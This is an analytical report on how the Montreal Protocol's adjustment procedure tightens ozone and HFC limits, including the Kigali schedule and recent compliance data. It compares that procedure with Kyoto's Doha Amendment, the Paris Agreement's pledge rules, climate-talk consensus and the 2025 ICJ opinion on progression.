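The case for acting in 2007 rested on climate change as much as on ozone. HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and *Governments Agree to Accelerated*, a news text on the website of the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau, linked the decision to growing evidence of this. The United States had put forward its own proposal. EPA's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* compared the climate benefit to eliminating the emissions from powering 40 per cent of American households for thirty years.

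In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties also agreed that funding for developing countries would be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs" of the faster schedule. The money was to come from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing countries' extra costs under the protocol. The parties told the fund to revise its rules on factories set up after 1995 and on "second conversions", in which firms that had already switched chemicals once had to switch again. Without that revision, a firm that had moved from CFCs to HCFCs could have had to pay for the second switch itself.

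Some supporters of the acceleration had to change little. The European fluorocarbon producers' group EFCTC noted that the adjustment would hardly affect the European Union, whose own law already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010. Delay would have made a later deal harder, because under the 1995 rule any growth in a developing country's consumption up to 2015 would have raised its limit for the next 24 years. The new baseline, agreed in 2007, did not entirely remove this problem, because it was based on consumption in 2009 and 2010, which countries could still increase.

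The funding promise probably mattered most to the outcome. Evidence about warming gave all parties a reason to want faster cuts, but developing countries had to make most of the new cuts, and the decision that set the dates for those cuts also offered to pay for them. The fund still needs regular contributions to keep that promise. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for 2027–2029, to cover both HCFCs and HFCs. Of that total, $335 million was already in the fund.

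#### How countries have met the limits

The developing countries' 67.5 per cent cut in HCFCs took effect in 2025. By 28 August 2026, 136 of 198 parties had sent the Ozone Secretariat their data for that year, including 103 developing countries. Only two of those developing countries exceeded their HCFC limits, and none of the 33 industrialised parties did. Congo consumed 3.58 weighted tonnes against a limit of 3.30, and Equatorial Guinea consumed 4.63 against 2.05.

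Sixty-two parties had not yet reported, so more cases may appear. Some existing cases may turn out to be reporting errors, as did five of the eight possible breaches of the HFC or methyl bromide limits in 2024 that were still unresolved after the previous year's review. Argentina reported 19.2 weighted tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025 against a limit of zero and had not yet explained the figure.

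Atmospheric measurements provide a check on reported consumption that does not depend on governments' honesty. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) describes a study that found the first recorded fall in atmospheric HCFCs, of about three-quarters of a percentage point. The fall is consistent with the reported decline in consumption, but it cannot be used to separate the effect of the 2007 adjustment from that of stricter national laws such as the EU's. The adjustment is the more likely cause in countries that had planned no cuts before 2040.

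### Loosening by the same procedure: Quito, 2018

The HCFC ban agreed in 2007 gave industrialised countries the servicing allowance for cooling equipment but no exemption for essential uses. The parties had promised to consider such exemptions by 2015. They acted in Quito in November 2018, just over a year before the ban was due to begin. By then, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had reported that laboratories, fire protection and a few other uses would still need HCFCs after 2020. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* records this reasoning.

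The adjustment allows countries to use the 0.5 per cent for three more purposes: servicing existing fire-fighting equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. It does not raise the 0.5 per cent. It also lets the parties permit further production or consumption that they agree is essential, with no numerical limit. The same changes apply to developing countries from 2030. According to the United Nations notice, the adjustment took effect for every party on 21 June 2019.

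This was a small loosening, judged by the limit for the same party on the same date. The procedure therefore does not guarantee that limits only tighten, because a majority large enough to tighten a limit could also weaken it. A country that wanted the stricter rule could not hold the others to it by refusing to ratify the change. The difficulty of assembling such a majority and the requirement for an expert assessment protect the limits. As with the exemption for essential CFC uses in 1992, the flexibility may even have helped the ban start on time.

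### Can a meeting bind a country without its legislature?

The adjustments raise a constitutional objection because officials at an international conference set limits that bind a country whose legislature has never voted on them. For example, the United States ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in 1994, when industrialised countries faced only a freeze on methyl bromide. Two adjustments then turned the freeze into a ban without another ratification vote in the Senate.

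Defenders of the procedure answer that a legislature consents to later adjustments when it approves the protocol. It approves the adjustment procedure too, including the rule, quoted in the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, that these decisions "shall be binding on all Parties". It also knows which chemicals the procedure can reach, and the country can withdraw from the treaty. This answer is stronger for a narrow technical power than for a broad one. A legislature can reasonably accept an unknown date for phasing out a known chemical, but it is much harder to say that it has consented when it knows neither the subject nor the likely cost.

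American judges came close to this question in 2006, in a suit the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, brought against the EPA over its rule for the 2005 methyl bromide exemptions. NRDC argued that the agency had ignored conditions the treaty's parties had agreed on. The rule allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new supply, although existing stocks seemed at least as large as all the critical uses approved for the year. It also let other users draw on those stocks, and the agency had not rechecked whether the approved amount was the smallest feasible. NRDC's expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

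The D.C. Circuit accepted that NRDC's members faced enough risk to sue, but rejected the claim. It held that the parties' decisions on exemptions are not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the protocol in the United States, and that federal courts cannot enforce them. Judge Randolph wrote that treating them as law would mean Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. To avoid that problem, the court read the exemption clause as an "agreement to agree" whose results are political commitments. Randolph compared it to a fuel-saving treaty under which a later meeting set a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and wrote that nobody would think the meeting had changed American law.

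The ruling does not settle the status of adjustments. Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted that Congress had defined the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The court also accepted without question that the 2005 ban, which came from an adjustment, was part of the treaty. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". Both the treaty and the statute therefore support adjustments more strongly than exemption decisions. But the court's constitutional concern could also apply to adjustments, because a statute that adopts future adjustments in advance gives a meeting of governments some power over domestic rules.

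Congress had already limited that power for methyl bromide. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to follow the protocol's phase-out schedule but be no stricter than the version in effect on 21 October 1998. A later adjustment could still have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA would have needed a new statute to enforce a faster phase-out at home.

Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, said the case had wide implications and noted the attention commentators were paying to the court's constitutional argument. Critics of the ruling replied that it confused whether a decision binds a country under international law with whether that country's courts will enforce it. A decision can be binding without being enforceable in domestic courts, so calling the exemption decisions political commitments does not show that the United States was free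 to ignore them.

The wording of the ban supports the critics. It sets consumption at zero except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" critical uses. American growers could lawfully use new methyl bromide in 2005 only because the parties had made such a decision. If that decision had no legal effect, the limit would have been zero. The court could answer that the treaty's text gives legal effect to the permission but not to the conditions attached to it. A government could then use the permitted tonnage, and only diplomacy could hold it to the conditions.

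## HFCs under the Kigali Amendment: a long fixed schedule, 2016–2026

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer (Du Toit, 2023, *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*). The Montreal Protocol therefore did not list them. An adjustment can change limits only for listed chemicals, so the parties had to amend the treaty to control HFCs. They did so in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The Kigali Amendment gave every country a fixed schedule of reductions, with the last due in 2047. By November 2026, the parties had not tightened any of these reductions.

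The ozone treaty had created much of the demand for HFCs, because manufacturers adopted them to replace CFCs and HCFCs. World consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the tenth anniversary. Some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The parties controlled HFCs under the ozone treaty rather than leaving them to the climate treaties because substitutes already existed for many uses, and a limit on production and consumption suited HFCs better than a limit on emissions.

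The American environmental group NRDC was among the first to propose such an amendment, in 2008, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026), written by NRDC staff. Governments then negotiated for seven years. In 2016 they still had four rival texts, which the secretariat merged in its *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016). They reached agreement at 7.45 in the morning, after an all-night session.

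The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, a little over two years after its adoption. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report that lists the 22 others, including Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Seven countries had joined in the previous year, but many delegates had hoped for every party to ratify in time for the anniversary.

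The United States remains bound by the Kigali Amendment. Kaur and colleagues counted it among the ratifying countries in October 2026, and it is not on the November list of countries outside the amendment. Its notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement did not affect its duties under the Montreal Protocol.

### The schedule and the baselines

Like the limits for other chemicals, the HFC limits apply to weighted totals, but each gas is weighted by its global warming potential, which measures how much a tonne of it warms the climate compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The totals are therefore in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each limit is a percentage of the country's baseline, which is its average HFC level over three years plus a share of its HCFC baseline, the reference level for its HCFC limits. The table draws on the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* and a UNEP fact sheet.

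| | Industrialised countries | Article 5 parties, Group 1 | Article 5 parties, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC years in the baseline | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Limits, as a share of the baseline | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |

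Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All other developing countries are in Group 1. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan follow a gentler version of the industrialised countries' schedule, with 25 per cent of the HCFC baseline added and smaller cuts until 2029.

The amendment also widened the adjustment procedure to let the parties change the global warming potentials as well as the limits, according to the text published by the Ozone Secretariat. Such a change could shift the total for a country that uses several HFCs, by an amount that depends on its mix.

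### Results so far

According to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing, almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries, the fall began in 2023, a year before their first limit took effect.

If developing countries' consumption was already falling in 2023 while the world total was still rising, industrialised countries must have consumed more that year. Their limit was due to drop from 90 to 60 per cent of the baseline in 2024, so companies may have been stocking up. Developing countries had a reason to buy before 2023, because whatever they consumed from 2020 to 2022 raised their baseline. Some of the change in consumption around 2023 could therefore reflect the timing of purchases, and one year of decline is weak evidence that the decline will last.

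The parties dealt with their first possible breaches of the HFC limits in November 2025. They asked Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan and Zambia for plans to return to compliance, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025), a report on the meeting by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. By June 2026 Zambia and Saint Vincent were back within their limits. In a briefing that month, EIA (2026) listed five developing countries above their baselines: Albania, Armenia, Cabo Verde, Mali and Mongolia. Armenia's figure is for 2023, before the limit applied. All five consume small amounts of HFCs, so they hardly affect the world total.

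### Why the first step is easy

Developing countries draw up national plans for meeting their HFC limits, and the Multilateral Fund approves and finances them. EIA found that in 69 of the 84 plans approved by June 2026 (82 per cent), the target for 2029 was higher than the country's average HFC consumption in 2020–22. These countries can therefore use more HFCs than they did in 2020–22 and still comply with a "10 per cent reduction".

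The reason is the HCFC share in the baseline. Negotiators added it because countries giving up HCFCs would need HFCs to replace them in some equipment. The 65 per cent equals the HCFC limit that applied to developing countries from 2020 to 2024, but EIA puts Group 1 countries' average HCFC consumption in 2020–22 at only 41 per cent of the HCFC baseline. The formula therefore allows for HFCs to replace HCFCs that many of these countries had already stopped using.

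If HCFCs make up a share *s* of a country's baseline *B*, its average HFC consumption in the baseline years was (1 − *s*)*B*. A reduction of *r* sets the limit at (1 − *r*)*B*, which is below that earlier consumption only if *r* is larger than *s*. The 10 per cent step in 2029 therefore requires a cut from the 2020–22 level only where HCFCs make up less than 10 per cent of the baseline.

EIA's figures for plans that countries submitted in June 2026 follow this pattern:

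| Country | HCFC share of baseline | 2029 target compared with baseline | Compared with 2020–22 average | Compared with 2024 consumption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bhutan | 50% | −10% | +82% | +85% |
| Brazil | 27% | −10% | +23% | +50% |
| Thailand | 27% | −20% | +10% | +45% |
| Nigeria | 23% | −17% | +8% | −14% |
| Zambia | 15% | −10% | +6% | +2% |
| Uganda | 8% | −10% | −2% | −1% |

Thailand and Nigeria offered to go further than the treaty requires, but their targets still exceed their average HFC consumption for 2020–22. Brazil consumed HFCs equivalent to 43.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. Its treaty limit will not fall below that amount until 2040.

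Even a loose limit can have some effect. The secretariat's briefing cites a projection that, without the amendment, world HFC emissions would have almost tripled, from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. Demand for air conditioning is rising quickly in many of these countries, and a ceiling somewhat above past consumption could stop the later part of that growth. It also gives manufacturers and importers notice that the limits will eventually constrain them. But high compliance with the first step is weak evidence of how countries will cope with the later ones.

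The baseline period for Group 2, 2024 to 2026, is still under way. Each extra tonne consumed in those years adds a third of a tonne to a country's baseline, and so about 5.3 tonnes to its total allowed consumption between 2028 and 2046. The United Arab Emirates reported HFC consumption of 149 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024, more than 20 per cent above India and Brazil combined. EIA calls this extraordinary growth. Its cause is not clear from the figures, but under the formula it raises the country's future allowance whatever the cause. The parties had faced the same problem with HCFCs in 2007, when they set a baseline two years in the future.

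### Has anyone proposed a faster schedule?

No adjustment has tightened the HFC limits, and no party appears to have formally proposed one. The only adjustment since the amendment entered into force took effect in 2019 and concerned HCFCs. A proposal for the November 2026 meeting would have had to reach the parties by early May, in time for their preparatory talks in July. *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), the International Institute for Sustainable Development's detailed record of those talks, does not list an HFC adjustment among the issues delegates discussed. The secretariat's account of what the November meeting decided does not mention one either.

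The closest the parties have come is a dispute over a funding study. In November 2025, one delegation wanted the study to estimate the cost for countries that chose to skip HFCs and move directly to uncontrolled alternatives. The others removed this after a long debate, according to IISD's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The final text does include a request for scenarios in which some countries voluntarily act ahead of their targets.

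Supporters of faster action have mostly concentrated on carrying out the existing schedule rather than tightening it. Rwanda leads the Friends of the Kigali Amendment, a coalition launched in September 2026. Its four priorities, as reported in RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026), are universal ratification, faster implementation, more money and partnerships, and industry leadership.

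#### The case that faster is cheaper

Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, argue that the slow schedule costs developing countries money. An air conditioner built for an old HFC needs that gas for repairs for as long as it runs, so each further year of sales adds years of demand for it. According to EIA data, servicing accounted for 38 per cent of the three most damaging HFC blends that developing countries used in 2024. A faster switch would avoid some of this demand and, Andersen, Hu and colleagues argue, cost the Multilateral Fund's donors less.

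The other savings in the paper come mainly from electricity. New equipment tends to be more efficient, so owners recover a slightly higher purchase price through lower bills, and cities get cleaner air because power stations burn less fuel. The main example is the Chinese market for room air conditioners, where manufacturers have largely replaced the blend R-410A far ahead of the treaty's dates. They switched to R-32, an HFC with roughly a third of the blend's warming effect, because it is cheaper to make and performs better in hot weather.

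This example also complicates the case for a stricter limit, because firms will adopt a better product without one if it is cheaper, as the Chinese firms did. Governments could also get most of the electricity savings through efficiency standards and leave the HFC schedule alone. The case for a faster limit is strongest where the market fails, such as when buyers look only at the purchase price or exporters sell off obsolete models. Delegates in Kigali raised the worry about obsolete models, particularly in Africa. A common limit that fell sooner would make this equipment harder to sell everywhere.

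#### Objections

Developing countries' objections concern heat, money and the order in which work is done. At the November 2025 meeting, Saudi Arabia, India, Kuwait, Bahrain, Lebanon and Malaysia stressed that the existing phase-down is already difficult, especially in very hot countries, and asked for adequate and predictable funding. Cuba and several island states point out that a small country must still train technicians and run a licensing system, so its costs per tonne are high. EIA found countries paying anywhere from $2.80 to $420 a kilogram for refrigerant-grade propane, one of the main alternatives to HFCs.

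In July 2026 Lesotho asked for a study of nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas that the protocol does not control, but withdrew the request so that African countries could discuss it further among themselves. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and others, still opposed the idea, arguing that any new commitment could endanger work on existing ones. Governments that resisted even a study on these grounds would very likely resist steeper HFC cuts.

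Industry's difficulties vary by product. Propane is highly flammable, which limits how much a room air conditioner can safely hold. Foam makers in many developing countries still use an HFC because the newer blowing agents cost more. Medical inhalers need propellants that meet strict safety standards, and India told the July talks that patents were slowing its manufacturers' switch. Some fire protection systems, including those in aircraft, have no fully workable alternative. These are stronger reasons for exemptions or later dates in particular sectors, both of which the parties have granted for other chemicals, than for keeping a national limit that many countries could meet while increasing their use. HFC makers also have a more general reason to object, because a faster phase-down would cost them market share and profits, as Andersen and colleagues concede.

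### The November 2026 meeting

The parties met in Kigali again from 2 to 7 November 2026. Their main decision was the $695 million package for the Multilateral Fund, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The parties' expert panel had estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks. The agreed package was little more than half of the lower figure.

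The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because the generous baselines also affected the estimate. The panel told the United States in July that it had calculated the required reductions from countries' baselines rather than their actual consumption, so it priced some cuts from levels countries had never reached. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for estimates based on actual use, while China, Indonesia and others wanted funding to match the needs the panel had identified. The Ozone Secretariat says the final sum ensures adequate support for work on both HCFCs and HFCs.

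The meeting made less progress on HFC-23, one of the most powerful greenhouse gases the protocol controls. Factories produce it unintentionally, mainly when they make HCFC-22, and since 2020 the amendment has required them to destroy it as far as practicable. In 2025 scientists' estimate of world emissions, based on the amount in the air, exceeded the total derived from countries' reports and known sources by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. At the warming potential the protocol assigns to HFC-23, that equals roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as the total HFC consumption of the United Arab Emirates.

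The expert panels found no new industry or source that could explain the difference. Some factories may be releasing gas that they report as destroyed, or the methods for estimating emissions may be wrong, but the available data are not enough to determine which. In Kigali the parties encouraged countries to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements, but did not require it, and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

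The parties also failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations, which would fill gaps in the network, particularly in the global South, and could help trace such emissions to a region. They reached no decision on a proposal to improve import licensing, data reporting and action against illegal trade, and will take it up again in 2027.

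## From Kyoto commitment periods to the Paris pledge rules

No climate treaty has a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which let a single meeting tighten the limits for every party. The two treaties that deal with national emission targets, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, were both adopted under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its parties meet every year at the Conference of the Parties (COP). Under Kyoto they negotiated binding targets for industrialised countries one commitment period at a time, whereas the Paris Agreement lets each country write its own pledge.

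### Kyoto's second round of targets

Kyoto's first "commitment period" ran from 2008 to 2012. It required 37 industrialised and formerly communist states and the European Union to cut emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels, according to a summary by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court.

The negotiators knew that one period would not be enough, so Article 3(9) of the Kyoto Protocol required the parties to start considering targets for the next period at least seven years before the first one ended, which meant by the end of 2005. But it gave no date for finishing the talks and no default target in case they failed. New targets also needed an amendment, and no country's target could change without its written consent. The Montreal Protocol's HFC rules, by contrast, already include a schedule of reductions.

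The parties agreed on the second period in Doha, about three weeks before the first one ended. According to IISD (2020), the Doha Amendment covered 2013 to 2020 and aimed to cut the participating countries' emissions to 18 per cent below 1990 levels. It could not take effect until three-quarters of Kyoto's parties, or 144 countries, had accepted it, a step equivalent to ratification. The dates in the table come from the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), the official treaty record.

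| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2012 | Parties adopt the amendment |
| 1 January 2013 | Second period begins |
| 26 April 2013 | United Arab Emirates is the first to accept |
| 2 June 2014 | China accepts |
| 21 December 2017 | European Union accepts |
| 2 October 2020 | Nigeria's acceptance completes the 144 |
| 31 December 2020 | Amendment enters into force, and the second period ends |

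The amendment thus took effect on the last day of the eight years it governed. The Montreal Protocol's first adjustments had taken eight months to take effect. The amendment nearly missed even that last day, because it could take effect only 90 days after the last acceptance it needed. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that Nigeria accepted it with hours to spare.

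Much of the delay came from the high threshold. Only 37 countries had targets for the second period, so at least 107 of the 144 required acceptances had to come from countries that the amendment did not require to cut emissions. These countries had little reason to oppose the amendment, but also little reason to accept it quickly. About 60 countries had accepted it when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015.

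Several of the largest emitters stayed out of the second commitment period. The United States had never joined Kyoto, and Canada had withdrawn from it. Japan and Russia remained parties but took no targets for the second period and did not accept the Doha Amendment. New Zealand accepted the amendment without taking a target. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had targets in the amendment but had not accepted it when it entered into force.

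The late start probably changed emissions less than one might expect from the dates. When the European Union accepted the amendment in 2017, it declared that its own laws for meeting the target were already in force. A country's target also covered its total emissions over all eight years, so the parties could still check the result afterwards. The ICJ considers that missing a Kyoto target may breach international law. But the amendment could not put legal pressure on a reluctant government during the period.

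#### A quick way to raise a target

FDFA's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*, a summary by the Flemish government, notes that the amendment also made it easier for a country to strengthen its own target. The amendment called such a change an "adjustment", as the Montreal Protocol does, but the procedure was much narrower because a country could propose a stricter figure only for itself. The secretariat had to circulate the proposal at least three months before the next meeting, where it would pass unless more than three-quarters of the parties present and voting objected. With 150 countries voting, 113 would have had to object to block a proposal. An adopted figure would bind the country from the following 1 January, without further ratification.

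No country appears to have used the procedure. It became law on 31 December 2020, so a stricter target could have taken effect no earlier than 1 January 2021, when the period was already over. A country could have applied the amendment provisionally before then, but the legal obstacle it removed was not the main one. The European Union had a stricter target ready. In a footnote to the Doha text, reproduced in the Asia Pacific Energy Portal's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*, it repeated an offer to cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2020 if other developed countries made comparable commitments and developing countries contributed adequately. This condition was very hard to meet with the United States, Canada, Japan and Russia all outside the second period, and a faster procedure for changing the EU's own target did not make other countries act.

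The parties have not set a third period. Kyoto remains in force, but it has required no new cuts since 2020.

### The Paris rules, article by article

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement chose its verbs carefully, because "shall" normally creates a legal duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, counts these verbs in Article 4, which contains most of the rules on pledges. Eleven of its nineteen paragraphs use "shall", three use "should", two use "may" and one uses "can". "Will" appears three times, including in the rule that each pledge go further than the last.

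| Article | Rule | Verb | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Prepare, communicate and maintain successive pledges | shall | Duty |
| 4.2 | Pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them | shall | Duty to make best efforts |
| 4.3 | Each new pledge is a progression beyond the current one and reflects the party's highest possible ambition | will | Disputed |
| 4.4 | Developed countries take the lead with absolute targets for their whole economies | should | Recommendation |
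| 4.8 | Provide the information needed to understand the pledge | shall | Duty |
| 4.9 | Communicate a pledge every five years | shall | Duty |
| 4.11 | Change an existing pledge at any time to raise its ambition | may | Permission |
| 14 | Take stock of collective progress every five years | shall | Duty of the parties' joint meeting |

Lawyers call the first duty in Article 4.2 an obligation of result, which a country breaches whenever it fails to submit a pledge. The second is an obligation of conduct, which a country breaches only if it fails to use all the means at its disposal.

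Article 4.11 serves roughly the same purpose as the Doha procedure, with even fewer formalities. A country can strengthen its pledge in any year without anyone's approval. The article does not mention weakening a pledge, so whether a government may lower its pledge before it expires depends partly on how strictly one reads Article 4.3.

Under Article 14, the results of the stocktake "shall inform" the parties as they update their pledges, but only "in a nationally determined manner". Each government must therefore take account of the results but decides for itself how to respond.

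#### The cycle from 2015 to 2030

| Year | Pledges | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First round, mostly submitted before the Paris conference | |
| 2020–21 | Second round | |
| 2021–23 | | First global stocktake |
| 2024 | | First national progress reports due in December, then every two years |
| 2025 | Third round, for the period to 2035 | |
| 2028 | | Second global stocktake due to finish |
| 2030 | Fourth round due, for the period to 2040 | |

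Each stocktake ends two years before a round of pledges is due, which gives governments time to use its findings. But those pledges mostly concern a later target year. The first stocktake found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall 43 per cent below their 2019 level by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. The pledges due in 2025 were for 2035. A country whose 2030 target was too weak could revisit it under Article 4.11 but had no duty to do so.

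Countries are also supposed to submit their pledges 9 to 12 months before the year's conference, so that the secretariat can add them up. Few did so in 2025. Only 64 parties submitted new pledges between the start of 2024 and 30 September 2025, covering about 30 per cent of world emissions in 2019, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee that can take up a missing pledge, and Rajamani reports that by April 2025 it had begun considering the cases of 171 parties. The committee must work in a "non-punitive" way, so these governments faced questions rather than sanctions. Compliance with even the clearest duty in the cycle, submitting a pledge on time, therefore depends largely on governments wanting to avoid embarrassment.

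### Why climate meetings decide by consensus

The UNFCCC requires its parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, and they have never agreed on the draft rule about voting. Since the 1990s they have applied the other draft rules without it, so decisions of substance need consensus, which in practice means that no party formally objects. Unlike a party to the Montreal Protocol, an objector in the climate talks cannot be outvoted, and any country that values this veto can also block the adoption of a voting rule.

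The one way around this is to amend the UNFCCC itself, which the parties can do by a three-quarters vote as a last resort, though the amendment binds only those that ratify it. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed amending Articles 7 and 18, which concern the conference's powers and each party's vote, but the proposal first needs a place on the agenda. According to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting reform, the parties left it in abeyance on 9 November 2026, the opening day of that year's conference in Antalya, Turkey. Tuvalu asked for a working group on voting options.

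The Antalya conference also showed that each side could veto the other's proposals. The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an overall agreement, the Antalya Pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that many developing countries had earlier refused to include a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and blame the EU for the collapse.

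The need for consensus has also kept the parties from agreeing on guidance about what a pledge should contain. They postponed the question in Paris in 2015, again in 2018 until 2024, and again in 2024 until 2026. They failed again in Antalya, and under one of the draft rules the item moves automatically to the next conference, as does the item on how the parties make decisions. The first draft of the pact had proposed consultations on reforming the process and a dialogue in June 2027, as Goodfellow notes, but still described the process as "consensus based".

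Some governments have responded by acting outside the formal talks. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. Such a coalition can act without the consent of unwilling countries, but it cannot bind them because they have not joined.

A fallback vote would make it easier for the Paris conference to adopt guidance, budgets and collective statements, but would not by itself give it the powers of the Montreal Protocol's meeting of the parties. The Paris Agreement gives its parties no power to set one another's targets, so the conference could not write a country's pledge for it, even unanimously. To tighten pledges by majority vote, the parties would need a voting rule and an amendment giving them the power to bind one another.

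### Is progression a legal duty?

The meaning of "will" in Article 4.3 determines whether a country breaks the law by submitting a pledge no stronger than its last one. The ICJ addressed this question in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the UN General Assembly. Such opinions do not bind states, but other courts give them considerable weight.

Some governments told the Court that Article 4.3 merely encourages ambition and that each country may define its own pledge. China called nationally determined action the "principal approach" to climate change in its written statement. The United States argued that the Court should treat this approach as reasonable because nearly all states had chosen it.

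The Court disagreed. It acknowledged that the drafters had written "will" rather than "shall", but read the word "in a prescriptive sense", so that a country's pledges "must become more demanding over time". It also held that a pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which it took to be 1.5°C. In its view, the duties to explain and account for pledges would be meaningless if governments could put whatever they liked in them. Each country must therefore do its utmost to make its pledge as ambitious as possible. How much this requires depends on the country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances.

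In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement*, Le Moli welcomes this reading as better reflecting the agreement's spirit. Rajamani shares the aim but finds the reasoning about "will" weak. The other two uses of the word in Article 4 are predictions: emissions "will" take longer to peak in developing countries, and more support "will" allow them to do more. The negotiators used "shall" eleven times to create duties. She concludes that Article 4.3 creates a strong expectation but not an obligation. Her criticism is more telling because she was outside counsel for Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the campaign for the opinion.

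She also doubts the Court's treatment of 1.5°C as the agreed goal. The Court relied on conference decisions from 2021 and 2023, but these also reaffirmed the treaty's full range, from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C. She thinks the Court had a stronger basis for holding that pledges must meet some standard of content, because it could draw on climate science, the duty to prevent harm and the rulings of other courts.

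Even on the Court's reading, the duty to progress may not require much. The Court did not define how large a step counts as progression, so a government could argue that one extra percentage point five years later is enough. Its more demanding standard is that all pledges "when taken together" must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. But the Court did not divide the necessary cuts among countries, so if the total falls short, each government can claim that its own share was adequate.

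#### How governments have responded

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by Vanuatu, to follow up the opinion, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it, according to IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026). Like the opinion, the resolution is not binding. It calls on countries to comply with their obligations as the Court clarified them and asks the Secretary-General to report on ways to advance compliance, according to Inside Climate News' *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion*.

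The vote is an imperfect guide to who accepts a duty of progression. The American representative, quoted in Rive's *UN General Assembly endorses ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, objected to "inappropriate political demands relating to fossil fuels" and to the mandate for the report. China voted in favour, according to E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*, although it had defended national determination before the Court. Negotiators had altered the text significantly before the vote, which probably made it easier to support.

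Governments have been more cautious in the climate talks, where their words could affect their own pledges. At the COP in Belém, Brazil, four months after the opinion, they did not mention it in their decisions. They reaffirmed the full temperature range and only "encouraged" one another to align their pledges with net zero emissions by around mid-century. As of March 2026, Rajamani had found references to the opinion only in recent pledges from small island states, such as the Bahamas, Tuvalu and Vanuatu.

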